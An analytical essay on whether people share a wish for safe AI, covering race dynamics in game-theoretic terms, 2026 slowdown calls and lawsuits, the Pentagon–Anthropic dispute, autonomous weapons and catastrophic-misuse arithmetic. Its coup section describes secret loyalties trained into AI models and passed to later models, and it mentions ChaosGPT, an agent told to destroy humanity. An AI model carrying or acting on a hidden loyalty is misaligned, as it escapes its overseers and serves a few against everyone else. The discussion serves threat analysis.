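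If one of them hurries, it wins 90% of the time but raises the risk to 10%. It can expect 0.9 × (0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 40) = 84.6, and its careful rival 0.9 × (0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 40) = 41.4. If both hurry, each again has an even chance of winning, the risk is 15%, and each can expect 59.5.

| A company's expected payoff | Its rival is careful | Its rival hurries |
|---|---|---|
| It is careful | 68.6 | 41.4 |
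| It hurries | 84.6 | 59.5 |

Each company does better by hurrying, whatever its rival does. If the rival hurries, the company gets 59.5 by hurrying and 41.4 by not hurrying. If the rival doesn't hurry, it gets 84.6 or 68.6. So both companies hurry and get 59.5 each, although they would have got 68.6 each if neither had hurried. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The public is also worse off, because it faces a 15% risk of disaster instead of 2%, and most people have little to gain from one company beating the other.

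Now suppose losing is worth 90, because the company that comes second still has customers and a good product. If the rival is careful, a company gets 93.1 by being careful and 89.1 by hurrying. If the rival hurries, it gets 81.9 by being careful and about 80.8 by hurrying. Being careful is now the better choice in both cases, even if neither company has become more virtuous.

In a narrow range in between, a company does best to match its rival. If losing is worth 85, for example, a company with a careful rival gets 90.7 by being careful and 88.7 by hurrying, while a company whose rival hurries gets 77.9 by being careful and 78.6 by hurrying. Both would prefer to be careful, but each has reason to be only if it expects the other to be careful too.

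### How bad it is to lose

Shah, however, told AI Impacts that even if the US and China each thought that whoever built AGI first would win the universe, extinction would still be worse than losing, so he would expect significantly less risky behaviour. He also doubted that the race has a point at which one side can say it has won, because capabilities keep improving even if one side has more of them than the other.

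Both points favour being careful in the example. With these probabilities, being careful is the better choice whatever the rival does once the gap between losing and disaster is about seven times the gap between winning and losing. If disaster means that everyone dies and losing means being the second-biggest AI company, that ratio seems easy to reach. Someone who believes the race is a prisoner's dilemma has to explain why the race's leaders would disagree.

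Some leaders apparently believe the AI race has a finish line. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* quotes President Trump saying "Whoever wins AI, wins" and Treasury Secretary Bessent saying of a Chinese lead that "nothing else would matter". People who believe this will see losing as much closer to disaster, and they will act on that belief whether or not Shah is right about the finish line. The same column describes a newer two-player model from KU Leuven, a Belgian university, and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit. In one of its scenarios, the leader pauses and the laggard sprints to catch up. Cutting off the laggard's supply of chips doesn't end that scenario, but it ends when the laggard comes to see a catastrophe as worse than it had thought.

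Wanting AI to be safe can make losing the race look worse. A company that thinks its rivals are careless has an extra reason to beat them, and if every company thinks so, they will all race partly for the sake of safety. Amodei (2026) relies partly on this kind of reasoning in *We Must Pace the Frontier* when he argues that not building AI would deprive humanity of its benefits or leave AI to authoritarian powers.

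### The calls for a slowdown

In 2026 the leaders of several AI companies said that they wanted to slow down, which makes the year a useful test of whether rivals can act on a shared wish. In June Anthropic said that it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing the development of the most advanced AI. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark compared the situation to driving a car with only a gas pedal. In late July, after the break-in, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Fortune (2026) lists Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among them. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown. Their explanation of why they needed help matches the race model. They wrote that each company and country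 "is under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" (quoted in thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

Pachocki went further, saying that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer (quoted in Sloan, 2026, *Pacing consensus*). He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common.

Then, on 12 September, Amodei published his essay. *From AI race to AI brakes* (Sharma, 2026) reports that he had seen little sense in a slowdown in 2023, when models were too weak to act coherently as agents. Now he thought an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels could reduce the risk substantially. He proposed giving outside evaluators the same access as employees, then coordination among companies in democratic countries, and finally coordination with China. Altman and Elon Musk, who runs the rival SpaceXAI,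 agreed with him the same day. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct but the details needed work.

A company can let in evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Anthropic committed to doing so and OpenAI said it would follow. If losing is worth 85 in the example, this could be enough, because each company could check that the other was being careful and would then want to be careful too. If losing is worth 40, a company does better by hurrying even if it is certain its rival is being careful, so the companies would need a binding agreement.

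### The antitrust suit

Six days after the essay, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press story, reports their claims that the public statements of 12 September were part of an illegal agreement to slow down, and that slowing down would reduce the value of what subscribers pay for. The plaintiffs also cite the employees' statement from July. They object to rivals agreeing to slow down together, not to a company slowing down by itself.

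If the plaintiffs are right about the law, the companies may each slow down alone but may not agree to slow down together. In the first version of the example, a company that slows down while its rival hurries goes from 59.5 to 41.4, whereas slowing down together would take both companies from 59.5 to 68.6. Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver for some conversations about safety. Altman thought that companies could begin the work without one, according to the Los Angeles Times (2026). Two weeks before the suit, lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws had urged the companies to cooperate. They wrote in a letter, published by the New York State Assembly (2026), that coordinated efforts to pace AI were probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

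The plaintiffs' worry is still reasonable. When companies agree to compete less, their customers often get a worse deal, and safety would be an excellent excuse for such an agreement. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the AI industry should be allowed to police itself, and notes that Anthropic is both winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown hurts a company less when it is ahead. The plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between AI companies control its safety. He and Amodei both want AI to stay under human control, but they disagree about who should ensure that.

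The suit is only a partial test, because a complaint contains one side's allegations and the companies may never have agreed to anything. Musk's statement that "Dario is right" didn't commit anyone to a particular speed. Governments were also less keen on the slowdown than the companies. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected it and that China's *Global Times* newspaper called it an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

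By November, Amodei was proposing principles for legislation, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). A law could solve much of the problem inside the US because it would bind every company at once, without a private deal between them. But it would not bind companies in China, so American politicians who think losing to China would be a disaster have a reason to vote against it.

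## The case that people want AI to control or harm others

Some sceptics of the convergence claim doubt that people all want AI to be safe. They argue that law-abiding people often want AI to serve them in ways that harm or control others. A general wants AI that helps to kill enemy soldiers, and a shop may want AI that talks customers into spending more than they meant to, though neither has to be malicious. If such people are common, reading (b) of the claim, that people do not want AI to harm or control anyone, is false.

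### Whose goals the AI serves

*Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) divides the problem of aligning AI into direct and social alignment. An AI system has direct alignment if it pursues its operator's goals, regardless of the effects on other people. It has social alignment if it pursues society's goals, taking into account everyone it affects. The operator is whoever creates, runs and controls the system, so the term covers both developers and users.

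One of their examples is Mark, who builds a system that recommends posts on a social network. He designs it to keep people on the site, but it also makes them more politically polarised. If this dismays Mark, direct alignment has failed, because he gave the system too narrow a goal. If he finds out and carries on anyway, the AI is doing what its operator wants, and the failure is one of social alignment. The software and its effect on politics are the same in both cases, but better engineering could help only if Mark is dismayed by the effect.

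The two kinds of alignment diverge because of externalities, which here are harms that an AI system does to people who neither agreed to them nor get compensation. Korinek and Balwit mention people under surveillance and job applicants whom a system unfairly rejects. Direct alignment would be enough if operators cared about everyone else as much as themselves, because they would then treat these harms as their own. Most people do care about strangers, but less than they care about themselves.

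Suppose an action gains the operator G and costs other people H. The operator gives their losses a weight w, where 0 means that he ignores them and 1 means that they matter to him as much as his own. A directly aligned AI takes the action if

G > w × H.

If society counts everyone's gains and losses equally, a socially aligned AI takes it only if G > H. So the two disagree whenever G lies between w × H and H. For example, a shop's AI might sell a customer a useless warranty, which earns the shop £30 and costs the customer £50. An owner who cares half as much about the customer as about himself still wants the sale, because £30 is more than half of £50. He would call it off only if he cared more than 60% as much about the customer as about himself.

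Korinek and Balwit would still allow some externalities, as society does when a company improves its product and takes customers from its rivals. But society often disagrees about which harms to allow, and the economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that, under fairly mild conditions, no method short of dictatorship can always combine people's preferences into one consistent ranking. Korinek and Balwit therefore settle for a partial ranking, which includes only comparisons that nearly everyone agrees on. If nearly everyone prefers A to both B and C, but people disagree about B and C, a socially aligned AI never picks B or C when A is available, but it has no instructions for choosing between B and C. Korinek and Balwit expect larger groups to agree on fewer comparisons, and by that reasoning humanity as a whole would agree on the fewest.

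### Weapons that choose their own targets

Weapons are meant to harm people who haven't agreed to it. In Ukraine both sides jam the radio links between drones and their pilots, so a drone that can find its target without a pilot is very useful to the soldiers who launch it. They want it to have excellent direct alignment, although the soldiers it targets would rather it didn't exist.

Most governments say they want limits on lethal autonomous weapons. In December 2025, the UN General Assembly voted 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions, to adopt *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), a resolution affirming that international law applies to these weapons. Support has apparently held up in 2026. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* reports almost the same number in favour of what seems to be this year's text.

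The few opponents of such resolutions include some of the countries most able to build the weapons. On the same day in 2025, the Assembly voted by 167 to 5 to continue discussing military AI more generally. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, the five were the US, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi. Another resolution, which demanded that humans keep control of nuclear command systems that include AI, passed by 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. Six of the nine nuclear-armed states voted against it.

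These six governments probably don't want AI to launch nuclear missiles. Three of them, the US, Britain and France, had promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. A government may vote no because it dislikes other countries telling it how to run its forces. A yes vote is also weak evidence of what a country wants if the country has no nuclear weapons and little prospect of getting them, because it gives up nothing by voting yes.

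Talks on binding rules are a better test, because a country with advanced weapons would have to give something up. A week of negotiations in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 with an agreement to keep talking. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* reports that countries will "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, with no commitment to make it binding. Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026) reports that about 100 countries had backed regulating weapons with little or no human oversight, while the US, Russia and Israel were opposed. The talks run by consensus, so a single country can block a deal.

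### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Governments also use AI on their own citizens. Korinek and Balwit point out that surveillance used to take so much labour that governments reserved it for important targets, so a law against watching everyone was unnecessary. With AI, watching everyone takes little labour. A woman whose child has gone missing may want the police to search the footage from every camera in the city, and the thousands of people whose faces they check will have no say in it.

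In early 2026 the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, wanted Anthropic to let it put Claude to "any lawful use", according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic vs Pentagon*. Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The department threatened to label the company a "supply chain risk", and officials raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defence.

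Anthropic was willing to help with war. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that he believed deeply in using AI to defend democracies and defeat their autocratic adversaries. The department was already using Claude for intelligence analysis and simulations. Amodei objected to mass surveillance of citizens as incompatible with democratic values, but he objected to fully autonomous weapons mainly because he considered current AI too unreliable for them.

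NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the Pentagon has said it doesn't intend to use Claude for either purpose. The Pentagon objected to a supplier having a veto. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, defends this position for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but thinks that a vendor the military depends on creates too much uncertainty if it reserves control over lawful uses.

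The government carried out its threat. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes how Trump and his defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, told all federal agencies to stop using its products and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it. The judge called the record the government submitted to justify these actions "slim". In August she ruled that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for its criticism.

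A federal appeals court in Washington then sided with the Pentagon by two votes to one on 25 September, in a case about a different law. The evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic's statement that a potential operation would break its terms of use. According to the law firm Steptoe's summary, *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the court found it reasonable for the Pentagon to fear that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as saying that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The dissenting judge thought the law required malicious intent.

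On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to rehear it. The case was still open as of November, and in the meantime the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and can forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department.

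This dispute is evidence against reading (b). Both sides want AI to help the US defeat its enemies, which will involve harming some of them. If the Pentagon's account of its intentions is true, neither side wanted Claude to spy on Americans en masse. They mainly disagreed about who should set Claude's limits. Korinek and Balwit recommended that society impose some norms directly on AI systems, as well as on their operators, so that an AI would respect a norm even if its operator didn't. Claude's refusals work this way, except that a company chose the norms. People who would welcome such limits may still doubt that a company should set them for an elected government.

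### Leaders who no longer need other people

Most people who want to seize power can't do it alone. In August 1991 hardliners in Moscow tried to overthrow the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. Officers of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days.

A leader needs the cooperation of soldiers, who can refuse an order, civil servants, who can leak it, and workers, who can go on strike. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report for the research nonprofit Forethought, that advanced AI could remove this need if AI systems did all these jobs under the leader's command.

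The report describes several routes to a coup. A head of state could openly replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey him even when he breaks the law. Someone senior at an AI company could train a secret loyalty into its models, which an army would then install without knowing about the loyalty. If those models helped to develop later ones, they could pass it on. Or a few people could keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it to do the planning, hacking and weapons design of an enormous expert staff. Each route depends on the AI being directly aligned with the plotters.

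The argument is mostly about what AI would make possible, not how many leaders would take advantage of it, but past coups give reason for concern. The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 coup attempts between 1950 and 2010, about half of which succeeded. The plotters risked prison or execution, and a leader with an obedient AI army would risk less. That record lends some support to Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung's suspicion that many people would seize power if it were safe. Many of these plotters presumably thought they were saving their country, unlike the small minority of people who want to cause mass harm.

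### What people would buy with aligned AI

Most people will never plan a coup, but Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher who writes about the technology's economics, argues that they will use aligned AI mainly to consume more. He thinks of aligned AI as roughly equivalent to a huge increase in human wealth, so he looks at how people use the wealth they already have. A typical American household spends about 3% of its budget on gifts and charity, and nearly all the rest on itself, its family and its friends. People today are many times richer than their ancestors, but they have not become selfless.

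Barnett also doubts that anyone would buy a saintly AI. Employers want to hire people who will work for them, not for humanity as a whole, and Barnett expects customers to choose AI the same way. In Korinek and Balwit's terms, he predicts the market will provide direct alignment and only as much social alignment as laws and customs require.

Barnett's main example of the harm this could do is eating meat. Many people who eat meat admit that they don't like animals to suffer, but they keep eating it because they enjoy it. He worries that the same could happen with AI systems if AI could suffer and suffering made it more productive.

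One objection is that people may run out of selfish things to spend money on. A person can enjoy only so many houses, while someone who wants to relieve suffering can always use more money, so moral aims might account for most spending in a very rich world. Barnett replies that people don't obviously give away a larger share of their income than their ancestors did. But if people became a hundred times richer and still gave away 3%, they would give away three times as much as they now spend on everything. Those donations would help if preventing the harm stayed cheap, but people that rich could also do far more harm by accident.

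Barnett isn't really claiming that people want AI to harm anyone. The meat-eater would happily eat the same meal without the suffering. Barnett also expects aligned AI to follow the law, since selfish people have good reason to avoid punishment. His argument is therefore stronger against (c), the claim that people will make sacrifices to prevent harm, than against (b). Still, the animal suffers just as much whether the person who pays for its meat is hostile or only unwilling to eat something else.

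### People who would hand over to AI

A few thoughtful people reject the shared preference on principle, because they don't think humans should always stay in charge. The best known is Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, for his work on training AI through rewards. In 2023 he recorded a talk called *AI Succession* for a conference in Shanghai. In his words, we "should prepare for, but not fear, the inevitable succession from humanity to AI".

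Sutton set out his reasoning on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in 2025. He thinks nobody speaks for humanity as a whole and people have no common view of how to run the world. He also argues that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, that they won't stop at human-level AI, and that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. He concludes that either AI or humans enhanced by AI will succeed us, and that we can choose to regard these successors as our offspring and be proud of them. His first premise comes close to denying the convergence claim, since he doesn't expect people to agree on enough to prevent this succession.

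Daniel Faggella, who runs the AI research firm Emerj, is more demanding. He hopes for a "worthy successor", an AI so capable and morally valuable that we would gladly let it determine the future in our place. He thinks it should be conscious and able to keep creating new kinds of value. He also wants governments to coordinate so that companies don't race to build an unworthy one.

Sutton and Faggella both believe that the handover could be good, and neither is arguing for cruelty. Many parents hope their children will outlive them and achieve more than they did, but the comparison with AI is weakened by the fact that children don't normally take over their parents' lives without asking. The main objection to succession is that billions of people would lose control of their future, and perhaps their lives, without having agreed to it. Even if succession were inevitable, that wouldn't make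 it right. Intelligence may also not be what makes a future worthwhile. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a technologically advanced society with nobody conscious to enjoy it, which he compared to a Disneyland without children. Faggella's conditions would rule out such a future if we could tell whether an AI is conscious, but nobody yet has a reliable test. Meeting those conditions wouldn't by itself answer the objection about consent.

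### The limits that opponents share

Defenders of the convergence claim can accept most of this and reply that people in conflict still want limits. Enemy soldiers may both support a rule against killing prisoners, since either could be captured. A burglar may want the police to come when someone breaks into his own house. People can share some rules without sharing aims, and a few rules might be enough to prevent the worst uses of AI.

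Disputes over military AI provide some evidence that people want AI to control or harm others. Citizen Digital's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* reports that 128 countries agreed on a text about autonomous weapons in September 2026, two months before the disappointing conference in Geneva. The text was not public at the time, but the director of Stop Killer Robots said it affirmed the need for human control, according to Deutschlandfunk's *Killer-Roboter* (2026). She also accused the US and Russia of trying to weaken it. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that OpenAI says its contracts with the Pentagon forbid mass domestic surveillance and the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons. If so, the Pentagon can accept limits much like those Anthropic wanted, at least under some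 arrangements for interpreting them.

Even ambitious leaders have a reason to accept limits. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar point out that nobody yet knows who will be in a position to carry out an AI-enabled coup. A president, a general and the head of an AI company might each enjoy having absolute power, but each is more likely to suffer under someone else's. So they could all support audits for secret loyalties, and rules that stop AI from helping anyone seize power. They should agree on such rules before one of them gets far ahead.

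The history of poison gas suggests that agreements of this kind may not protect people who can't retaliate. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of poison gas in war. In the Second World War, Britain and Germany both had large stocks, and neither used them on the other's troops, partly because each feared retaliation. Italy had also joined the protocol, but in 1935 and 1936 it used mustard gas on Ethiopians, who had none to use in return. So the ban was closer to Rawls' *modus vivendi* than to an overlapping consensus. Many of the people AI could harm would also be unable to respond in kind, such as a clerk whose employer puts him under surveillance or a country that has no drones.

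Criminal law protects people who can't retaliate because the state enforces it on their behalf. But no comparable authority governs the US, Russia and China, and after a successful coup the offenders would control the state. A shared wish for limits is therefore much less useful when the most powerful party would have to restrain itself than when someone independent can enforce them.

The defenders have a stronger case when they say that almost nobody wants an AI that no human controls. An army may want drones that choose their own targets, but it also wants to be able to call them back. A dictator wants an AI that obeys him. Korinek and Balwit thought in 2022 that humanity almost universally agreed on avoiding extinction and on keeping humans involved in the most important decisions autonomous weapons make. The UN votes suggest they were a little optimistic about weapons, at least if that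 agreement is meant to support binding rules, but they still seem right about extinction. Even Faggella would reject most of the uncontrolled AIs that someone might build, because he wants only a worthy one to take over.

So, given the reply, the part of the convergence claim about misalignment still holds, with a few principled exceptions. Reading (b) has to be weakened to the claim that people want some limits on how AI may harm or control others, but still disagree about what the limits are and who should enforce them.

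People may fail to avoid misaligned AI even though they agree that they don't want it. As in the race between companies, two hostile governments can both see an AI that nobody controls as the worst outcome and still gamble on building the most powerful AI, because each fears an AI controlled by its rival almost as much.

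## The case that a small malicious minority is enough

Governments, employers and companies that want AI to act against somebody usually hope to gain by it, so other people can sometimes deter them or offer them something better. A few people, though, want to kill on a huge scale and don't much care what happens to them afterwards. The convergence claim can still be true of nearly everyone else. But if AI lets a single person do enormous harm, everyone's safety depends on what the worst user does, even if most users are decent.

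### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Nick Bostrom set out the best-known version of this argument in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put any back. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks we have avoided drawing one so far through luck rather than careful policy.

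Bostrom's main example of this luck is nuclear weapons. They need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce, and only nine countries have the weapons. He imagines that physicists had instead found an easy way to set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, metal and glass. Governments couldn't keep the secret for long, because any inventive science student could work it out, and they couldn't rid the world of metal and glass. Some people would then blow up cities out of hatred, for ransom or just to see what would happen. A few hundred of them, acting independently and each destroying one city, could ruin civilisation.

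Bostrom calls people who would destroy civilisation even if they would suffer greatly for it the "apocalyptic residual". He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to this group, which would be more than 8,000 people worldwide. The threat of prison wouldn't stop them, even if the police were certain to catch them.

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, which is roughly the present situation, states can't reliably stop individuals from committing crimes, no world authority can reliably make states cooperate, and people's motives vary widely. At one extreme is the "apocalyptic residual", the people who would destroy civilisation even at great harm to themselves. By devastation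 he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. He regards the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. It also covers technologies that give ordinary governments or consumers incentives to act in disastrous ways, which doesn't require a malicious minority.

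The more destructive a technology is, the harder it can be to make and still threaten civilisation. Suppose any group of five semi-skilled people could build one small nuclear bomb in a year. Most cities might well survive. If such a group could instead make a germ that would kill billions in the same time, Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably end within a few years, because only one group would have to succeed.

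### How AI could bring motive and ability together

Bostrom's argument is about technology in general. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei explains why AI might be the technology that makes mass killing easy. He worries that even if companies solve misalignment, so that AI does what its users want, some users will want to do harm.

At present, a person who could release a plague is probably a highly trained, disciplined biologist with a good career and a lot to lose. People who want to kill strangers at random seldom have the skill or the patience. An AI that could guide someone through the whole process over weeks or months would give the "disturbed loner" the abilities of an expert. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, shows how much the missing skill has mattered. It tried to produce anthrax and Ebola but failed,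 even though one member had training in virology.

In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) cite an estimate that 30,000 people have the talent, training and access to create new pathogens. They argue that the chance of an engineered pandemic is proportional to that number, so if AI assistants gave a hundred times as many people this ability, the risk would also be a hundred times as high. This assumes that the people who gain the ability are no more likely than today's experts to want a pandemic. If Amodei is right about who has the motive, they would be more likely to want one, and the risk would grow faster than the number of people with the ability.

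A malicious user could also deliberately create the uncontrolled AI that almost everyone else wants to avoid. Hendrycks and colleagues describe ChaosGPT, an AI agent that was told to destroy humanity. Its creator, who may well have been joking, built it only a month after OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023. ChaosGPT looked up nuclear weapons, tried to recruit other AIs and posted on Twitter, but made no progress toward that goal.

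Amodei thinks the best objection to his argument is that people who could carry out such an attack may not want to. A germ could infect the attacker, is hard to aim at particular people, and doesn't suit the military fantasies of many violent men. Months of careful work might also bore them. Even once an attack becomes possible, he would bet against one happening right away. But he considers this weak protection, because the motive "only has to materialize once". How rare the motive is and how much AI helps are empirical questions, but some arithmetic can show how much depends on the answers.

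### The arithmetic

Suppose that N people have access to an AI system, that a share p of them want to cause mass harm, and that each of those has a chance q of succeeding in a given year. A randomly chosen user then has a chance pq of causing a catastrophe that year. The chance that none of the N users causes one is (1 − pq)^N, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − (1 − pq)^N ≈ 1 − e^(−Npq).

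The approximation is very close when pq is small. Npq is the average number of catastrophes to expect in a year.

| People with access (N) | Share who want mass harm (p) | Yearly chance that each succeeds (q) | Chance of at least one catastrophe a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1 in a million | 1 in 1,000 | about 63% |
| 1 billion | 1 in a million | 1 in 100,000 | about 1% |
| 10,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 1,000 | about 0.001% |

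These inputs only illustrate the formula and are not estimates. With the values in the top row, a catastrophe within the year is more likely than not, even though 999,999 users in every million don't want mass harm. A poll of 10,000 randomly chosen users would have about a 1% chance of including even one of the thousand users who do. Even a yearly risk of 1% adds up to about 39% over fifty years.

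*Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (Sotos, 2017) uses nearly the same formula to estimate how long a civilisation can last. Sotos supposes that E people or groups could each end it, and that each has a chance P of doing so in any year, through malice or accident. The civilisation then has a 50% chance of surviving for about 0.7 / (E × P) years.

Sotos, a physician, roughly estimated how many people might be able to use a future genetic weapon by counting people who had written scientific articles on genetic techniques. Almost 180,000 had written five or more in eight years. If only 10,000 people had such a weapon, and each had a one-in-ten-million chance of using it in a given year, civilisation would have a 1% chance of ending within ten years and an even chance of ending within about 700. If a million people had it, each person's yearly chance of using it would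 have to be below one in a billion to keep the ten-year risk down to 1%. Sotos suspects that human nature makes such a low chance impossible.

All these calculations assume that attempts are independent, which is doubtful because killers copy one another. Amodei notes that serial killers were very common in the 1970s and 1980s, and that serial killing later declined while mass shootings became more common, although no new technology explains the change. One successful attack with AI might inspire several more, but governments would probably respond with measures that made the next attack harder.

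Attackers may also all face the same safeguards. Suppose everyone uses one AI system, and its safeguards have an even chance of holding. If they hold, nobody succeeds. If they fail, each malicious user has a 1 in 500 chance of success. The average chance is still 1 in 1,000, as in the top row of the table. But the chance of at least one catastrophe falls from 63% to 0.5 × (1 − e^(−2)), or about 43%, while the chance of three or more in the same year doubles from 8% to 16%. So the formula can overstate the risk of at least one catastrophe and understate the risk of several in the same year.

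### Making the minority smaller

Bostrom thinks that shrinking the malicious minority, perhaps through better mental health care or work against extremism, would help little. He guesses that halving this minority, which he calls the "apocalyptic residual", would reduce the risk it poses by only 5% or 10%.

Bostrom's reason is that nobody knows how destructive the technology would be. It might take one malicious person to devastate civilisation, or it might take thousands. Halving the residual prevents the disaster only if the number needed is more than half the residual's current size but no more than all of it. Bostrom spreads his uncertainty about that number evenly over several factors of ten. The chance that the number falls in that range is about 10% if he uses three factors of ten and about 5% if he uses six, which fits his guess.

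In the formula, the effect of halving p depends on how high the risk already is. If the yearly risk is 1%, halving p cuts it to 0.5%. If the risk is 63%, halving p cuts it only to 39%, and if Npq is 10, it makes hardly any difference. Reducing malice is therefore much more effective, in proportion to the risk, where attacks are already hard to carry out.

### Mistakes by well-meaning people

Well-meaning people can also take a disastrous step. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider people who all want what is best for everyone, and who can each take some step without the others' permission. Each estimates the value of the step, with some random error, and goes ahead if it seems to do more good than harm. If the step is in fact harmful, it will still happen if just one person overestimates its value badly enough.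 The more people who could take the step, the more likely it is that one of them will, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse.

If ten well-meaning developers, none of them unusually careless, each have an independent 5% chance of wrongly releasing a dangerous AI, the chance that at least one of them does so is about 40%.

In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy Australian landowner, imported a dozen or two rabbits from England for hunting and a touch of home. Many other people could have done the same and hadn't. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. Hendrycks and colleagues give an example with AI, in which a research team hoping to save lives publishes a system that can do biological research. Other teams may think this too dangerous, but their caution doesn't help once one team has gone ahead. If that team mistakenly releases an open-weight model, whose trained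 parameters anyone can download, run and alter, a terrorist can use it to do harm.

Shared good intentions are much more useful against error than against malice. People who want the best for everyone have a reason to listen when others disagree with them. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that such people could take a vote, follow existing laws and customs, or demand stronger evidence before acting when many others could also act. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to stop research that combined DNA from different sources until they had discussed its safety, and the pause held until they met at Asilomar, California, the next year. An agreement like this can work among scientists who share a goal, but a member of the apocalyptic residual would ignore it.

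One objection is that people who defied the majority have often turned out to be right. Bostrom and colleagues admit this and mention Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked secret documents about the Vietnam War although most colleagues with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* uses their admission to argue that acting without society's consent has mostly been good. That may be true of leaks and inventions, although successes are probably easier to remember than failures. But a history of survivable mistakes, such as introducing rabbits to Australia, is a poor guide to steps that could kill millions of people.

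### Defenders have AI too

Almost a billion people would like to stop the thousand malicious users in the example, and they have the same AI and far more money. Better defence lowers q in the formula. If defenders can make each attempt a hundred times less likely to succeed, the yearly risk falls from 63% to 1%, even with the same number of malicious users.

Whether they can do this depends on the offence-defence balance, or whether a technology helps attackers more than defenders. Amodei has some hope that defence could keep up with AI-led attacks in computer security if people invest in it properly, but he is much less hopeful about biology. A germ spreads on its own, while defenders have to notice it and then organise vaccines and treatment for enormous numbers of people. Sotos adds that a cure is useless until somebody has tested it, made perhaps billions of doses and given them to patients,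 and that each new germ may need a different cure.

The best defences would therefore work against many germs at once and be in place before an attack. Amodei mentions measures such as air purification and stockpiles of protective equipment. These would also help against natural pandemics, so governments could justify paying for them even if no terrorist ever uses AI. But an attacker needs to find only one unprotected place, so the defenders' greater numbers help only if they build these defences everywhere.

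### Limiting access

Governments and companies can also reduce N. If only 10,000 people have access, the example's yearly risk falls from 63% to about 0.001%. That figure assumes that the 10,000 are no more malicious than anyone else. If one person in a million is malicious, there is a 1% chance that the group contains one. If it does, the yearly risk is 0.1%, a hundred times the 0.001% estimate.

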